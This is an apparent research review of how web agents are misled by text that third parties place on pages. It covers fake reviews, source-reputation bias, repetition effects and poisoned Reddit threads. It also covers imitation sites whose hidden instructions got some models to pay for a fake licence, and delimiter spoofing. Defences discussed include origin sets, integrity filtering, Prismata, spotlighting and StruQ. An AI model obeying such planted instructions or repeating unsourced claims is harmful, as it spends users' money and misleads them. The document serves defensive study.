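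The researchers reported the flaws to the companies before publishing their work. FPT IS dates the disclosure to January 2026. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, but that as of July none had told his team of a fix, released or planned. Other researchers can repeat the benchmark tests with the team's published code. Promptfoo's *Agent data injection via trusted metadata spoofing* notes that this code leaves out working attacks on real products, so anyone checking those demonstrations will have to rebuild the attacks.

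## When third-party claims are believed because of the site around them

Alice's agent could ignore every command in the reviews, correctly identify where third-party text begins and ends, and still buy her a bad tie. A review can influence the purchase just by calling the tie good, and if the review is false, the agent makes a bad choice while doing what Alice asked.

Suppose the shop stocks two bow ties. One has an average rating of 4.5 stars, and the other has 40 reviews averaging 4.2. If the second tie's seller adds 25 fake five-star reviews, its average rises just above 4.5:

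(40 × 4.2 + 25 × 5) / 65 ≈ 4.51

The agent then orders the wrong tie just by reading reviews and pressing "Add to cart", both of which its task requires. A defence that limits the agent to what its task requires would therefore not stop the order.

Like human shoppers, an agent can fall for fake reviews. It may also give a stranger's claim extra weight because that claim appears on a well-known site, or repeat the claim as if the site had made it.

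### What one sentence in a listing is worth

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a seller's wording influences AI shoppers. They showed models pairs of headphones or coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one description, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the product. They then raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product at a price premium of *g*, the sentence's "price-equivalent" is

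PE = the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½

At equal prices, six of the wordings looked equally strong, because models chose the product at least 95% of the time with each. But their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, which on a £20 tie would be 32p to £4.28.

Many of the models were old by the time of the test, and GPT-4o was the reference. Buecheler and colleagues also caution that a high price-equivalent doesn't prove the model is irrational, since real popularity can be a good reason to buy something. But the seller wrote the claim, and the product description didn't identify the seller as its source.

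### The same content under a different name

Early research on what persuades language models looked at the text itself. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models a controversial yes-or-no question with two paragraphs, one supporting each answer, and recorded which paragraph the model's answer agreed with. When the models were asked directly which paragraphs were convincing, their answers had little to do with which paragraphs they had followed. An agent's account of why it believed a review is therefore poor evidence of what persuaded it.

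Later experiments changed the source and kept the content the same. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly small models. In one experiment, covering 3,855 events, models chose between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles about the same event. Swapping the outlets' names among the articles noticeably changed which ones the models chose, and telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to stop this.

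Some of these preferences are sensible. Models chose health papers labelled with the medical journal *NEJM* 96% of the time, but chose computer vision papers with the same label only 19% of the time. Khan and colleagues warn that an attacker could still exploit these preferences by imitating a trusted name.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested agents on live search results for products, hotels and research papers. They compared items that met the same requirements, and rotated the results so that each item appeared in every position. All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others. For example, all of them preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target.

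These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. The researchers paired items where one met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. The table gives the median results.

| Site offering the worse item | Site offering the better item | How often the agent chose the worse item |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
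| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

Better-written listings on the preferred sites might explain part of this gap, so the researchers also swapped the site names and addresses between items without changing the rest of the text. For products, an item's selection rate was 19 to 65 percentage points higher under a preferred site's name than under an avoided one's, depending on the model. The effect was smaller for hotels (2.5 to 24 points) and papers (9 to 21 points).

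Song and colleagues found that such preferences can arise when models learn to use a retailer's name as a shortcut for quality. They trained three small models to choose between products from invented retailers. When one retailer had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that retailer's product 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good.

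Agents also used a site's reputation to fill in missing information. When a listing didn't give a price, some agents justified choosing it by saying the site was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the site had no bearing on the price made almost no difference.

Song and colleagues identify a source by the domain in its web address, so a third-party seller's listing on Amazon counts as Amazon. Their results can't separate trust in a marketplace from trust in its sellers. If models identify sources the same way, any merchant on the marketplace can benefit from its reputation.

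### When sources disagree

For Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, the question was which source a model believes when two contradict each other. They took fictional people, places and organisations from an existing dataset, so that models couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and presented two tables that differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality. They first measured how likely the model was to choose table A's version with no sources named (context *C*), then attributed each table to a source (context *C*′) and measured again. The source preference is the change in probability:

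SP = P(A | *C*′) − P(A | *C*)

Across 13 open-weight models, information from government agencies carried the most weight, followed by newspapers, while named individuals and social media users carried the least. The models also gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

Repetition overturned this ranking. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and the government's once, all the models favoured the social media version. The average shift was 30 points, close to the 34 points when two different users each supplied a copy. When both users' names appeared above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded far more to repeated text than to the number of people who supplied it.

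This tendency is a problem for an agent that reads reviews. If a seller repeats a claim in the title, the description and the page's metadata, the model may treat it as better supported, even though every copy comes from the same source. Telling models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success combining extra training with a prompt about credibility, which reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model.

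### A comment on a well-known site

Given this ranking, a model should give a reader's comment on a newspaper's website more weight if it attributes the comment to the newspaper than if it attributes it to the reader. Schuster and colleagues presented their sources side by side, so their results don't show which source a model credits when one source's text appears inside another's page.

The closest experiment is in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026). Deep-research agents run many web searches and write a report with citations. The researchers found that related questions often led these agents to the same few Reddit threads and other user-written pages. They intercepted the search results and added a short recommendation for an invented product or business to one such page, without changing the live web.

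In the main test, the agents saw only the short extract that a search engine shows for each page, and the researchers added about 13 words to it. When a search returned the altered extract, 38% to 51% of reports mentioned the invented name. One agent, Co-STORM, received the extract in 60.6% of its runs and mentioned the name in 30.7% of all runs. In a separate test with full Reddit threads, the added text made up at most 4% of the thread, and agents that received it mentioned the name 30% to 53% of the time. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

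In one example, a Reddit thread contained a single sentence promoting a fictitious restaurant in Austin, and the report described the restaurant as "highly recommended", citing the thread. The citation led to the right page, but a reader would have had to search the thread to discover that the recommendation came from one stranger.

The experiment shows that a comment can get into an agent's report, but not that Reddit's name made the agent believe it. Almost everything on Reddit comes from users, so there is little text from the site's operator to compare the comments with. A direct test would use a newspaper article and a comment beneath it that disagree about a fact, and check whether the model is more likely to accept the comment's version when the page carries a more respected newspaper's name. None of the experiments described here does this.

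### Imitation sites

An attacker can also exploit a site's reputation by copying the site. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of 26 models on two fraudulent sites that the security company had found on the web. The first imitated documentation for a Python package and contained instructions for agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Four models (two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) made the payment, in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit.

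The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its metadata falsely named the real DeBank site as its publisher, and it contained hidden text instructing models to treat it as authoritative. Two models rated the imitation legitimate. GPT-5.4 did so when given the imitation with other web pages but not the real DeBank site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given only the imitation. When the testers supplied the real site for comparison, no model rated the imitation legitimate.

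The attackers owned both sites, so these results don't show how agents treat a stranger's text on an honest site. The pages also contained hidden instructions, so it's hard to tell whether agents believed the pages' claims or obeyed the instructions. Zscaler sells protection against such threats and ran the tests with an agent it had built. Still, the comparison with the real site suggests that models judge a claim about identity better when they have an independent record to check it against. A marketplace could provide such a record for its sellers.

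### How search engines dealt with borrowed reputation

Search engines faced a similar problem long before AI agents. They treated a link from a respected page as a sign of quality, so spammers posted links in the comments on other people's blogs. In 2005, Google introduced the "nofollow" attribute, which let a site mark links it didn't want counted as its recommendations. In 2019, it added separate attributes for user-written and paid links. A site can apply these labels without judging whether each comment is true.

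In 2024, Google also adopted a policy against "site reputation abuse", the practice of publishing third-party content on an established site to exploit the site's search ranking. The policy still allows ordinary reader comments and forums.

Neither measure stops a forum thread from ranking highly on its own. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) reports that user-written pages took the top position for 52% of product searches, mostly in Chinese. The researchers point out that a search engine retrieves such a page because of its domain, even though anyone with an account can write the text. An agent may read the page and repeat its claims in one step, whereas a person sees a link and decides whether to open it.

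### Who is responsible for a false review

Villa, Tan and colleagues' Prismata defence doesn't cover fake reviews, which they leave to platform moderation and the model's own reasoning. There is a good case for moderation, because a shop can see things that an agent reading the page can't: which accounts bought a product, when they posted and whether they share a payment card.

The evidence for relying on the model's reasoning is much weaker. Luo and Chen replaced real brands with invented ones in search results given to 12 models, without adding any instructions. When they altered the top three pages, the models recommended the invented brand in 13% to 74% of cases. They rewrote these pages whether or not outsiders could edit them, so the test gives an attacker more power than someone posting a review has. In a separate test with six open-weight models, altering only the top page fooled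 the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time.

Reasoning made this worse by 18 and 9 percentage points in the two models that the researchers tested with and without it. A prompt urging caution about unfamiliar brands also raised the rate, by an average of 10.5 points across the 12 models. Luo and Chen think the warning draws the model's attention to a name it would otherwise have dismissed. Models that noticed the invented brand and rejected it had reasoned at much greater length, so sustained scrutiny may still help.

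Checking for agreement between pages caught 90% of the invented brands but also removed 63% of the legitimate recommendations. Attackers can also fake agreement. The test material for *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) includes false claims supported by an apparent authority, a review and a forum post that cite one another. Models can't reliably spot a fake review from its wording either. The full title of *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) describes fake product reviews as "indistinguishable to humans and machines".

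The opposing argument is that the agent is responsible for some of these errors, whatever the platform does. If the seller says a tie is silk and the agent tells Alice that "according to the shop" it is silk, the agent has mistaken the claim's provenance, meaning who wrote it and how it reached her. Better moderation wouldn't correct this, because the agent would misattribute the claim even if it were true. Although the shop is better placed to decide whether a review is genuine, the agent controls how it attributes claims.

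### What correct attribution can fix

Naming the writer of a claim lets Alice judge it for herself. If she reads "The seller says it's silk, and two reviewers say it feels like polyester," she knows who has an interest in the sale, who claims to have handled the tie, and whom to ask for proof. She would learn none of this from "The shop describes the tie as silk."

Requiring an agent to link each claim to a particular writer can also expose false agreement. In Luo and Chen's tests, some models supported an invented brand by citing online community praise that appeared nowhere in the altered pages. An agent under this requirement would have found no writer for that praise. It would also find that three copies of a seller's claim came from one person.

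Information about the source can also improve an agent's choice. When Luo and Chen reordered the search results to put professionally edited pages first, shops second and user-written pages last, six models recommended the invented brand in 42% of cases instead of 50%. The reordering didn't require removing any legitimate pages, but most of the fake recommendations remained.

But a correctly attributed review can still be false. If a seller opens 25 customer accounts, the shop's records will list 25 customers, and an agent that copies those names accurately will still mislead Alice. Agents could ignore outsiders' text altogether, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that removing all user-written pages made the agents' reports worse, even though it stopped their attack.

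Attribution may also improve the agent's reports to Alice without improving its purchases. To check, researchers could run the price test used by Buecheler and colleagues twice, first with the bare claim that 10,000 customers chose the product and then with "the seller says" in front of it. If the model would pay the same premium both times, it would be giving the claim as much weight as before, even while correctly naming the seller as its source.

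## Working out who wrote each part of a page

Alice's agent can attribute the silk claim to the seller only if its software has data showing that the seller wrote it. Most sites don't give the agent that data, so each part of the page needs a label identifying who wrote it. The label can come from the web address that served the content, from a statement by the site or platform, or from the way the page is built.

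| Source of the label | What it can separate on the bow-tie page | What the agent relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Web origin | The shop's page from the advertiser's frame | The browser's record of addresses |
| Statement by the site or platform | Anything the shop keeps a record of, including the account behind each review | The shop's honesty and its software |
| Inference from page structure | Regions such as the reviews, the listing and the advertisement | A model's judgement and the developers' naming habits |

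### Labels based on the web address

The simplest label is an allowlist, a list of sites that the agent may visit. A company can write one for its own staff, but nobody has a good one for the whole web. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks* (2025) explains that Microsoft's SmartScreen, which blocks phishing and malware sites, has no list of trustworthy sites. Its closest equivalent is a list of high-traffic sites that are unlikely to carry the threats SmartScreen deals with. Even a list of trustworthy sites would not keep out third-party text, because many well-regarded sites publish text from their users.

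Chrome's published design is more precise than an allowlist. Parker describes two sets of origins that the browser keeps for each session. The agent can read content from the read-only set, and can also click and type on sites in the read-writable set. The browser doesn't send the model the contents of frames from any other origin. When the agent tries to add an origin, a separate gating function checks whether the task needs it. This function receives no web content, so a reviewer can't influence it to add his own site. When the model composes a web address, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because an address can contain stolen data.

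Suppose Alice asks an agent to find a tie recommended on a fashion forum and buy it from a shop. The forum would be read-only and the shop read-writable. If a forum post told the agent to send Alice's address to a stranger's site, the browser would block the visit. But the post could still affect what the agent does at the shop, because the agent has to carry information there from the forum. The shop's "Add to cart" button and the reply box under a review have the same origin, so permission to use one also covers the other.

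As a second check for this, Chrome uses a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, to approve or reject each action based only on metadata about it. The critic might veto a public reply containing a card number, depending on what the metadata includes. An element number alone wouldn't distinguish a reply from a purchase. The agent also tries to pause for permission before it pays for something or sends a message. Parker gives no success rates for any of these measures.

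Google's first version simplified the design by tracking only the read-writable set. This may be why Chrome with Gemini still used text from other companies' frames when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it in early 2026. They found that it met the preconditions for data theft between origins if an injection succeeded. Google Cloud has since described Chrome's auto browse feature as limited to origins strictly relevant to the immediate task.

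### What a platform knows about its authors

GitHub records which account wrote each comment and the account's role in the project. Agents often reach GitHub through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. In December 2025, GitHub added a "lockdown mode" to its MCP server (GitHub, 2025). In public projects, the mode withholds comments by anyone who lacks permission to change the project's code. If such a person opened the issue, the agent gets an error instead of the text.

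GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents on routine project work, have a more detailed system called integrity filtering. GitHub gives every item an integrity level:

| Level | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Merged | Accepted code changes and anything else on the project's main branch, whoever wrote it |
| Approved | Content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private projects |
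| Unapproved | Content from outside contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from people with no history on the project |
| Blocked | Content from accounts that the project has banned |

The project sets a minimum level, and a gateway removes everything below it before the model reads anything. By default, the minimum is "approved" for public projects, and private projects have none.

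This would stop the forged maintainer comment that Choi and colleagues demonstrated, because the gateway checks only the account GitHub recorded and would remove the stranger's whole comment before it reached the model. But Alice's agent would also miss the two users' reports that the maintainer's fix had deleted their settings. GitHub therefore suggests a lower minimum for agents that sort community reports, and no minimum for spam detection, as long as someone reviews the results.

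Maintainers can raise a single item to "approved" by adding a chosen label to it. This is an endorsement, like the guide owner's "Great tip from Dana", except that software can act on it. Projects can also let maintainers endorse an item with an emoji reaction (by default, a thumbs-up or a heart). Reactions are convenient but ambiguous, because a maintainer may give a thumbs-up to thank someone for a bug report without meaning that an agent should rely on it. Unlike a merged commit, a comment can also be edited by its author after a maintainer endorses it.

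GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a scheme that relies entirely on trust in maintainers. The filter labels a comment according to the account that posted it, so if an attacker took over a maintainer's account, his comments would be labeled "approved". A stranger's text would get the same label if an honest maintainer pasted it into her own comment. Permission checks can also fail. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes a flaw in lockdown mode that made the GitHub MCP server check permissions for every user with the first user's credentials.

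GitHub Next separates the program that assigns labels, called a guard, from the one that enforces them. The enforcing program only compares labels, so it doesn't depend on how GitHub works. A guard does depend on how its platform works, so each new data source needs its own, and Alice's shop may well have nobody to write one.

### Labels that a site puts on its own content

Standards for agents are beginning to give other sites a way to label what they supply. MCP already lets developers attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, including whether the tool changes anything and whether it deals with an "open world" of outside parties (Model Context Protocol, March 2026). The open-world hint is the closest to a provenance label, since text from outside parties may be untrusted. If a developer leaves the hints out, the standard defaults to the worst case.

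Five proposals for further annotations were open in March, including a draft on trust and sensitivity from GitHub and OpenAI. The existing hints describe a whole tool, which is the main difficulty for a mixed page because one tool may fetch the shop's prices and its reviews together. An interest group planned to discuss whether to label each response as well as each tool.

A server can also supply deliberately false hints, for example by labeling a tool read-only when it deletes files. The standard therefore requires agent software to distrust hints unless it has reason to trust the server. When developers first discussed the idea, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use a program could make of a flag it couldn't trust. According to the March post, hints can inform decisions such as when to ask the user, but guarantees have to come from network controls or sandboxes.

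WebMCP brings similar tools to web pages. A shop could offer one tool that returns prices and another that returns reviews, so the agent wouldn't need to read the page. Google (2026) advises sites to set the `untrustedContentHint` marker on any tool that returns users' content or outside data. If the shop marked only the review tool, the agent would receive the two kinds of text separately. This separation would fail if the price tool also returned a product title written by the seller.

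The marker's effect depends on the agent. In its companion guidance for agent developers, Google (2026) recommends giving marked output special treatment, but the sample instruction it provides is to treat everything from WebMCP as untrusted. An agent following that instruction would treat the shop's prices and the reviews the same way, so the shop's labelling would make no difference.

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent can do when a site labels every part of its pages. Their software replaces each untrusted part with a placeholder such as "review". If the agent needs something from a review, it asks a second, isolated model, which can reply only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. Alice's agent could ask how many stars a review gives and receive "5", an answer that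 can't contain an instruction. A reviewer could still make the isolated model return the wrong number, so the agent might buy the wrong tie.

The researchers built ten websites and gave three agents ten tasks on each. The agents completed about as many tasks with the masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, none of the strengthened WASP attacks succeeded. The labelling took little work, since 15 to 30 CSS selectors per site (rules that pick out parts of a page by type or name) covered all the untrusted regions on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit.

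Nikolić and colleagues assume that the site's owner is honest. But participants in a standards meeting recorded in W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025) doubted that owners would always have a reason to label content honestly. One, speaking as a developer for a publisher that doesn't want AI systems to use its articles, said he would want to mark all the content as untrusted and all the advertisements as trusted. Another imagined a shop that marks its real price "unsafe" and shows agents a "safe" button with a higher price.

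Participants also discussed whether an agent could at least accept warnings, since a label that steers it away from some text gives an attacker little power. One participant objected that a site could use such warnings to hide the information the user wanted. Still, a false assurance about the reviews could expose Alice's card, while a false warning would leave her with a worse choice of tie. This is a good reason for browsers to require more evidence for a label that raises trust than for one that lowers it.

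### How Prismata infers who owns what

Most sites supply no labels, so Villa and Tan designed Prismata to infer them from a page's HTML. Prismata limits what the labelling model sees at each step. This keeps an attacker's text from influencing the labels, as it could if the model were shown the whole page and asked which parts to distrust.

A browser represents a page as a tree, the Document Object Model (DOM), in which each element sits inside a larger one. The path from the root to the "Add to cart" button might run through the main column and the purchase box. Villa and Tan call this the button's *critical path*. The reviews are normally on another branch, so they aren't part of this path.

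The first component, the action gate, examines every button, link and form field. For each one, a model receives Alice's request and the element's critical path, and decides whether her task needs the element. If a malicious review isn't on the path, the model receives the same input as it would without the review, so the reviewer can't influence the decision, though the model may still make an ordinary mistake.

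The second component works out who owns each part of the page. It adapts K. J. Biba's 1977 integrity model, which was designed to keep unreliable data from contaminating reliable data. Under Biba's rules, a program may not read data of lower integrity than its own ("no read down") or write to data of higher integrity ("no write up").

In Prismata, a model labels each container before it sees anything inside. If a shop's developers named a container "review-card", the model labels it as user content, and software gives everything inside the same label without reading further. The software then locks the label, and no element can have a more trusted label than its parent. A reviewer can't make his text more trusted by writing "Official notice from the shop", because the container is already labeled as user content.

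A third model sees only Alice's request and decides which owners' content the task requires. Choosing the best-reviewed tie requires reviews, which become read-only, but not the advertisement, which Prismata removes. Each element then gets the lower of its two permissions:

capability(*e*) = min(gate(*e*), Biba(*e*))

On the bow-tie page, correct labels would give these results:

| Part of the page | Does the task need it? | Owner | What the agent can do |
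|---|---|---|---|
| "Add to cart" button | Yes | Shop's developers | Click it |
| Link to account settings | No | Shop's developers | Not use it |
| Text of a review | Yes, to read | User | Read it |
| "Reply" button inside a review | No | User | Not use it |
| Advertisement | No | External party | Not see it |

Ordinary software enforces the result by removing the advertisement from what the agent receives and rejecting any click on an element the agent has no permission to use.

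Taking the minimum means an attacker has to corrupt both decisions to gain a permission, but one cautious decision is enough to disable something Alice needs. If the shop puts "Add to cart" inside the seller's listing, the button may become read-only, which would stop the agent from buying the tie. Villa and Tan accept that some tasks require full use of untrusted regions and leave those tasks to future work.

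### Where an attacker's text can still reach the labeller

Villa and Tan distinguish three cases by where the attacker's text sits relative to the element he wants the agent to use.

In Case 1, the attacker's text isn't on the element's path. He writes a review telling the agent to reset Alice's password, but the link to her account settings is in the shop's menu. The action gate evaluates the link without the review as input and disables the link.

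In Case 2, the text is on the path, but the parser reaches a clue first. Suppose the direct-message button is inside a profile box that also has an outsider's display name in an image's alt text. The action gate may read whatever the outsider wrote there. But the developers named an outer container "user-profile", so the Biba parser labels the box before reaching the name, and the minimum rule keeps the button disabled.

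In Case 3, the text is on the path and no clue comes before it. If the outer container had a meaningless name, both models might read the display name before deciding, which might persuade them to allow the button. Only elements whose paths run through that text would be affected.

### How often the risky arrangement occurs

Villa and Tan surveyed saved pages from Common Crawl and Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks, to estimate how common Case 3 is. One model marked text written by outsiders, and another looked for a clue on the path before that text. They had refined the first model's instructions against pages they checked by hand.

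| Untrusted passages | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| All those found | 90,408 | 100% |
| With something to click or fill in below them | 1,086 | 1.2% |
| Of these, with no earlier clue | 94 | 0.10% |
| Of these, not ordinary links | 15 | 0.017% |

The sample size is slightly unclear. The paper's introduction mentions more than 1,500 sites, but its survey section describes 2,832 Common Crawl domains and the same number of Mind2Web pages, 5,664 pages in all.

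The percentages are shares of untrusted passages, so they don't measure the chance that an agent's next click is at risk. Most passages have nothing clickable below them, and a page with hundreds of comments adds hundreds of harmless passages to the total. If a shop put its only purchase button inside a seller's text, the percentage would barely change, but every purchase would depend on that button. Of the passages with something clickable below them, 8.7% had no earlier clue.

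Counting pages gives a more useful upper limit. If each of the 94 passages was on a different page, 1.7% of the surveyed pages had one, and 0.3% had one of the final 15. Both shares are still low, provided the models found the outsiders' text correctly. But an attacker can choose a site where the arrangement occurs, so an average over many sites doesn't describe the attacker's chances there.

The drop from 94 to 15 depends on treating links as harmless. Villa and Tan argue that following a link within a well-built site shouldn't change anything, and that links to other sites fall outside the attack they study. But in their experiments, attackers try to send the agent to a malicious site, and a click on a malicious link counts as a successful attack, so 94 is the better figure for a user worried about malicious links.

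### How Prismata performed

Villa and Tan tested Prismata in WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, with an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini. They inserted pop-ups that offered a false shortcut, claimed the task was already complete, or told the agent to ignore its instructions. They ran each experiment three times.

| Pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | With Prismata | Tasks completed without Prismata | With Prismata |
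|---|---|---|---|---|
| False shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| "Ignore instructions" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |

On average, attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, and task completion under attack rose from 4.5% to 23.0%. These are large effects, but the pop-ups imitate advertisements, which tasks rarely need, so Prismata can often remove them. A malicious review is harder to deal with when the task is to find the best-reviewed tie, because the agent has to read the reviews.

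When there was no attack, Prismata reduced the agent's task completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, or about one in nine of the tasks the agent would otherwise have finished. The agent failed about 70% of the tasks even without Prismata, so the reduction could be different for a more capable agent.

The researchers also ran WASP's attacks, in which the attacker can post only as an ordinary user. Without Prismata, one of the 21 attacks succeeded in one of the two settings, by changing the user's email address, and none succeeded with it. This is consistent with Prismata working, but one success is too few to measure an improvement, and zero out of 21 is compatible with a true success rate as high as 13%. In a further test on 20 tasks, attacks adapted to Prismata succeeded 65% to 100% of the time without the defence and never with it.

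### The accuracy and cost of the labels

Prismata's protection depends on how well its models label real pages. An expert spent about an hour labelling each of 20 saved pages by hand, and Villa and Tan compared these labels with those from six models. Precision is the share of elements allowed under the model's labels that the expert's labels also allowed, so low precision weakens security. Recall is the share of elements allowed under the expert's labels that the model's labels also allowed, so low recall makes the agent less useful.

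Every model's precision was above 93%. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest, at 98.7%, but its recall was only 82.7%, so it blocked about one in six elements that the expert would have allowed. It wrongly allowed elements less often, but those errors are potentially more serious. If it allowed 200 elements on a page, a precision of 98.7% would mean that the expert would have blocked two or three of them. Allowing a footer link by mistake is probably harmless, but allowing a reply box could let the agent publish Alice's card number.

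Prismata's extra model calls add time and cost. In matched runs of 20 tasks, the agent's own requests took 1,650 seconds without Prismata and 1,781 with it, and Prismata's three components added 2,347 seconds of requests. Some of these requests run at the same time, so the user's wait may grow by less than the total. The cost of a 20-task run rose from $1.11 to $1.62. Those figures depend on reusing labels from similar pages, so a first visit to an unfamiliar site would cost more.

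### What correct labels leave open

Prismata works on text and doesn't cover instructions hidden in images. It also depends on developers building pages in a way that shows who owns each part. Accessibility rules and search engines help, because both favour clear headings and meaningful structure. If a site uses generic container names, the models have fewer clues about ownership.

Nikolić and colleagues infer labels in a similar way for sites that supply none, but they first remove the page's content so that the model receives only its structure. They report high agreement with human labels on Booking.com, Reddit and GitLab, but their security guarantee holds only if every element is labelled correctly.

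Correct labels don't prevent an attack that stays within what the task permits, such as a fake review. This limit should also apply to the forged "Read More" button that led agents to buy a product. In that demonstration, the user had asked only for a summary of the reviews, so a correct action gate would have disabled "Buy Now" and blocked the click. But when Alice asks her agent to buy a tie, the gate has to leave "Buy Now" enabled. A forged button with the same number could then make the agent click "Buy Now" too early or for the wrong tie.

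## Telling the model where each piece of text came from

Suppose the labels on the bow-tie page correctly show Alice's software which words came from the shop, the seller, the customers and the advertiser. The software can remove the advertisement before passing the page to the model, but it still has to tell the model which of the remaining words are reviews, in a way that a reviewer can't fake and the model will act on.

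### Marking untrusted text in the prompt

The simplest method is to put markers before and after the outside text and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compares these delimiters with two stronger methods. In datamarking, software replaces every space in the outside text with a special character, so the marking runs through the whole text. In encoding, software converts the text into a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

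Hines and colleagues, all at Microsoft, generated 1,000 documents containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised these documents, the attack worked 50% to 60% of the time, and a warning in the prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters roughly halved the rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. But GPT-3.5 made mistakes decoding the text and did much worse on ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, so they recommend encoding only for more capable models.

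They advise against relying on delimiters, because a reviewer who knows the closing marker can type it into his review and make the rest of the review look like trusted text. Software can prevent this by choosing a new random marker each time, much as random identifiers protect a page's buttons.

Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control signals down the same line as callers' voices. People made free calls by imitating the control tones. Changing the tones' frequencies stopped accidental interference but not fraud, which ended only when phone companies moved the signals to a separate channel. Datamarking is like the change of frequency, because the marks and the reviewer's words still reach the model through the same channel.

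How much this helps Alice also depends on what the software marks. In AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks, the standard version of spotlighting puts one pair of delimiters around each tool response. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method against prompt injection, uses that version for comparison. Here is what it would tell the model about the bow-tie page, compared with marking each part:

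| Text on the page | One marker for the tool result | A marker for each part |
|---|---|---|
| "£20" | Outside text | Shop |
| "Hand-sewn silk" | Outside text | Seller |
| "Feels like polyester" | Outside text | Customer |
| "Half-price shoes" | Outside text | Advertiser |

Either version could help keep the model from following an instruction in a review, but only the version with separate markers shows that the seller made the silk claim and a customer disputed it.

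*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes this finer marking for email, with a marker inserted every eight characters in the fields an attacker could write: the sender, subject and body. Software could mark reviews the same way. But in tests, the markers worked mainly by breaking up the words of an attack, which made the model less likely to treat them as instructions, so a drop in attack success doesn't prove that the model identified where the text came from.

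### Training the model to respect the division

A developer can also train the model to treat marked text differently. In *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), applications submit the instruction and the data separately. Software joins the two with reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that could produce one. It repeats the deletion until nothing is left to remove, because deleting one forged marker can join the halves of another.

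Half the training examples were left unchanged. In the other half, any data had a second instruction added to it, sometimes after a fake answer that made the original task look finished. The correct response always ignored the added instruction, so the model learned to follow only instructions that appeared in the proper place.

This cut the success rate of every hand-written attack to 2% or less on two open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, including one attack that had worked 96% of the time. The models handled ordinary requests about as well as before. Attacks that a computer had optimised for each example were harder to stop. One that adjusts a string of characters using the model's internal calculations still worked 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%.

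StruQ has only one place for data, so the entire bow-tie page would go there. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. Chen and colleagues describe this as a generalisation of StruQ, with separate levels for system messages, user messages and tool outputs. They report that OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini.

Later designs have more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an 8-billion-parameter Llama model five levels, each with its own opening and closing tokens. A developer could assign the shop, the seller and the customers to different levels, but the levels determine whose instructions prevail, and none of these people should be giving Alice's agent instructions. The agent needs to know that the seller and the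 reviewer are different people, without ranking one above the other.

This training also makes labelling mistakes more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives text more influence once it has a privileged tag. If a browser puts a page's text into the user's message, a model trained to obey users may be more likely to obey a stranger's comment on that page.

### How models infer who is speaking

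All these methods assume that the model relies on the marker to tell whose text it is reading. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* tested this. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for five roles, including user, tool and the model's own reasoning. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

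The probes were also applied to real conversations stripped of their original tags. When users' messages were wrapped in tool tags, the probes still assigned 76% to 88% probability to the user role across four open models, and never more than 20% to the tool role. Sounding like a user therefore had much the same effect inside the model as a user tag. In one conversation, text that resembled the model's reasoning scored about 85% as reasoning even inside user tags.

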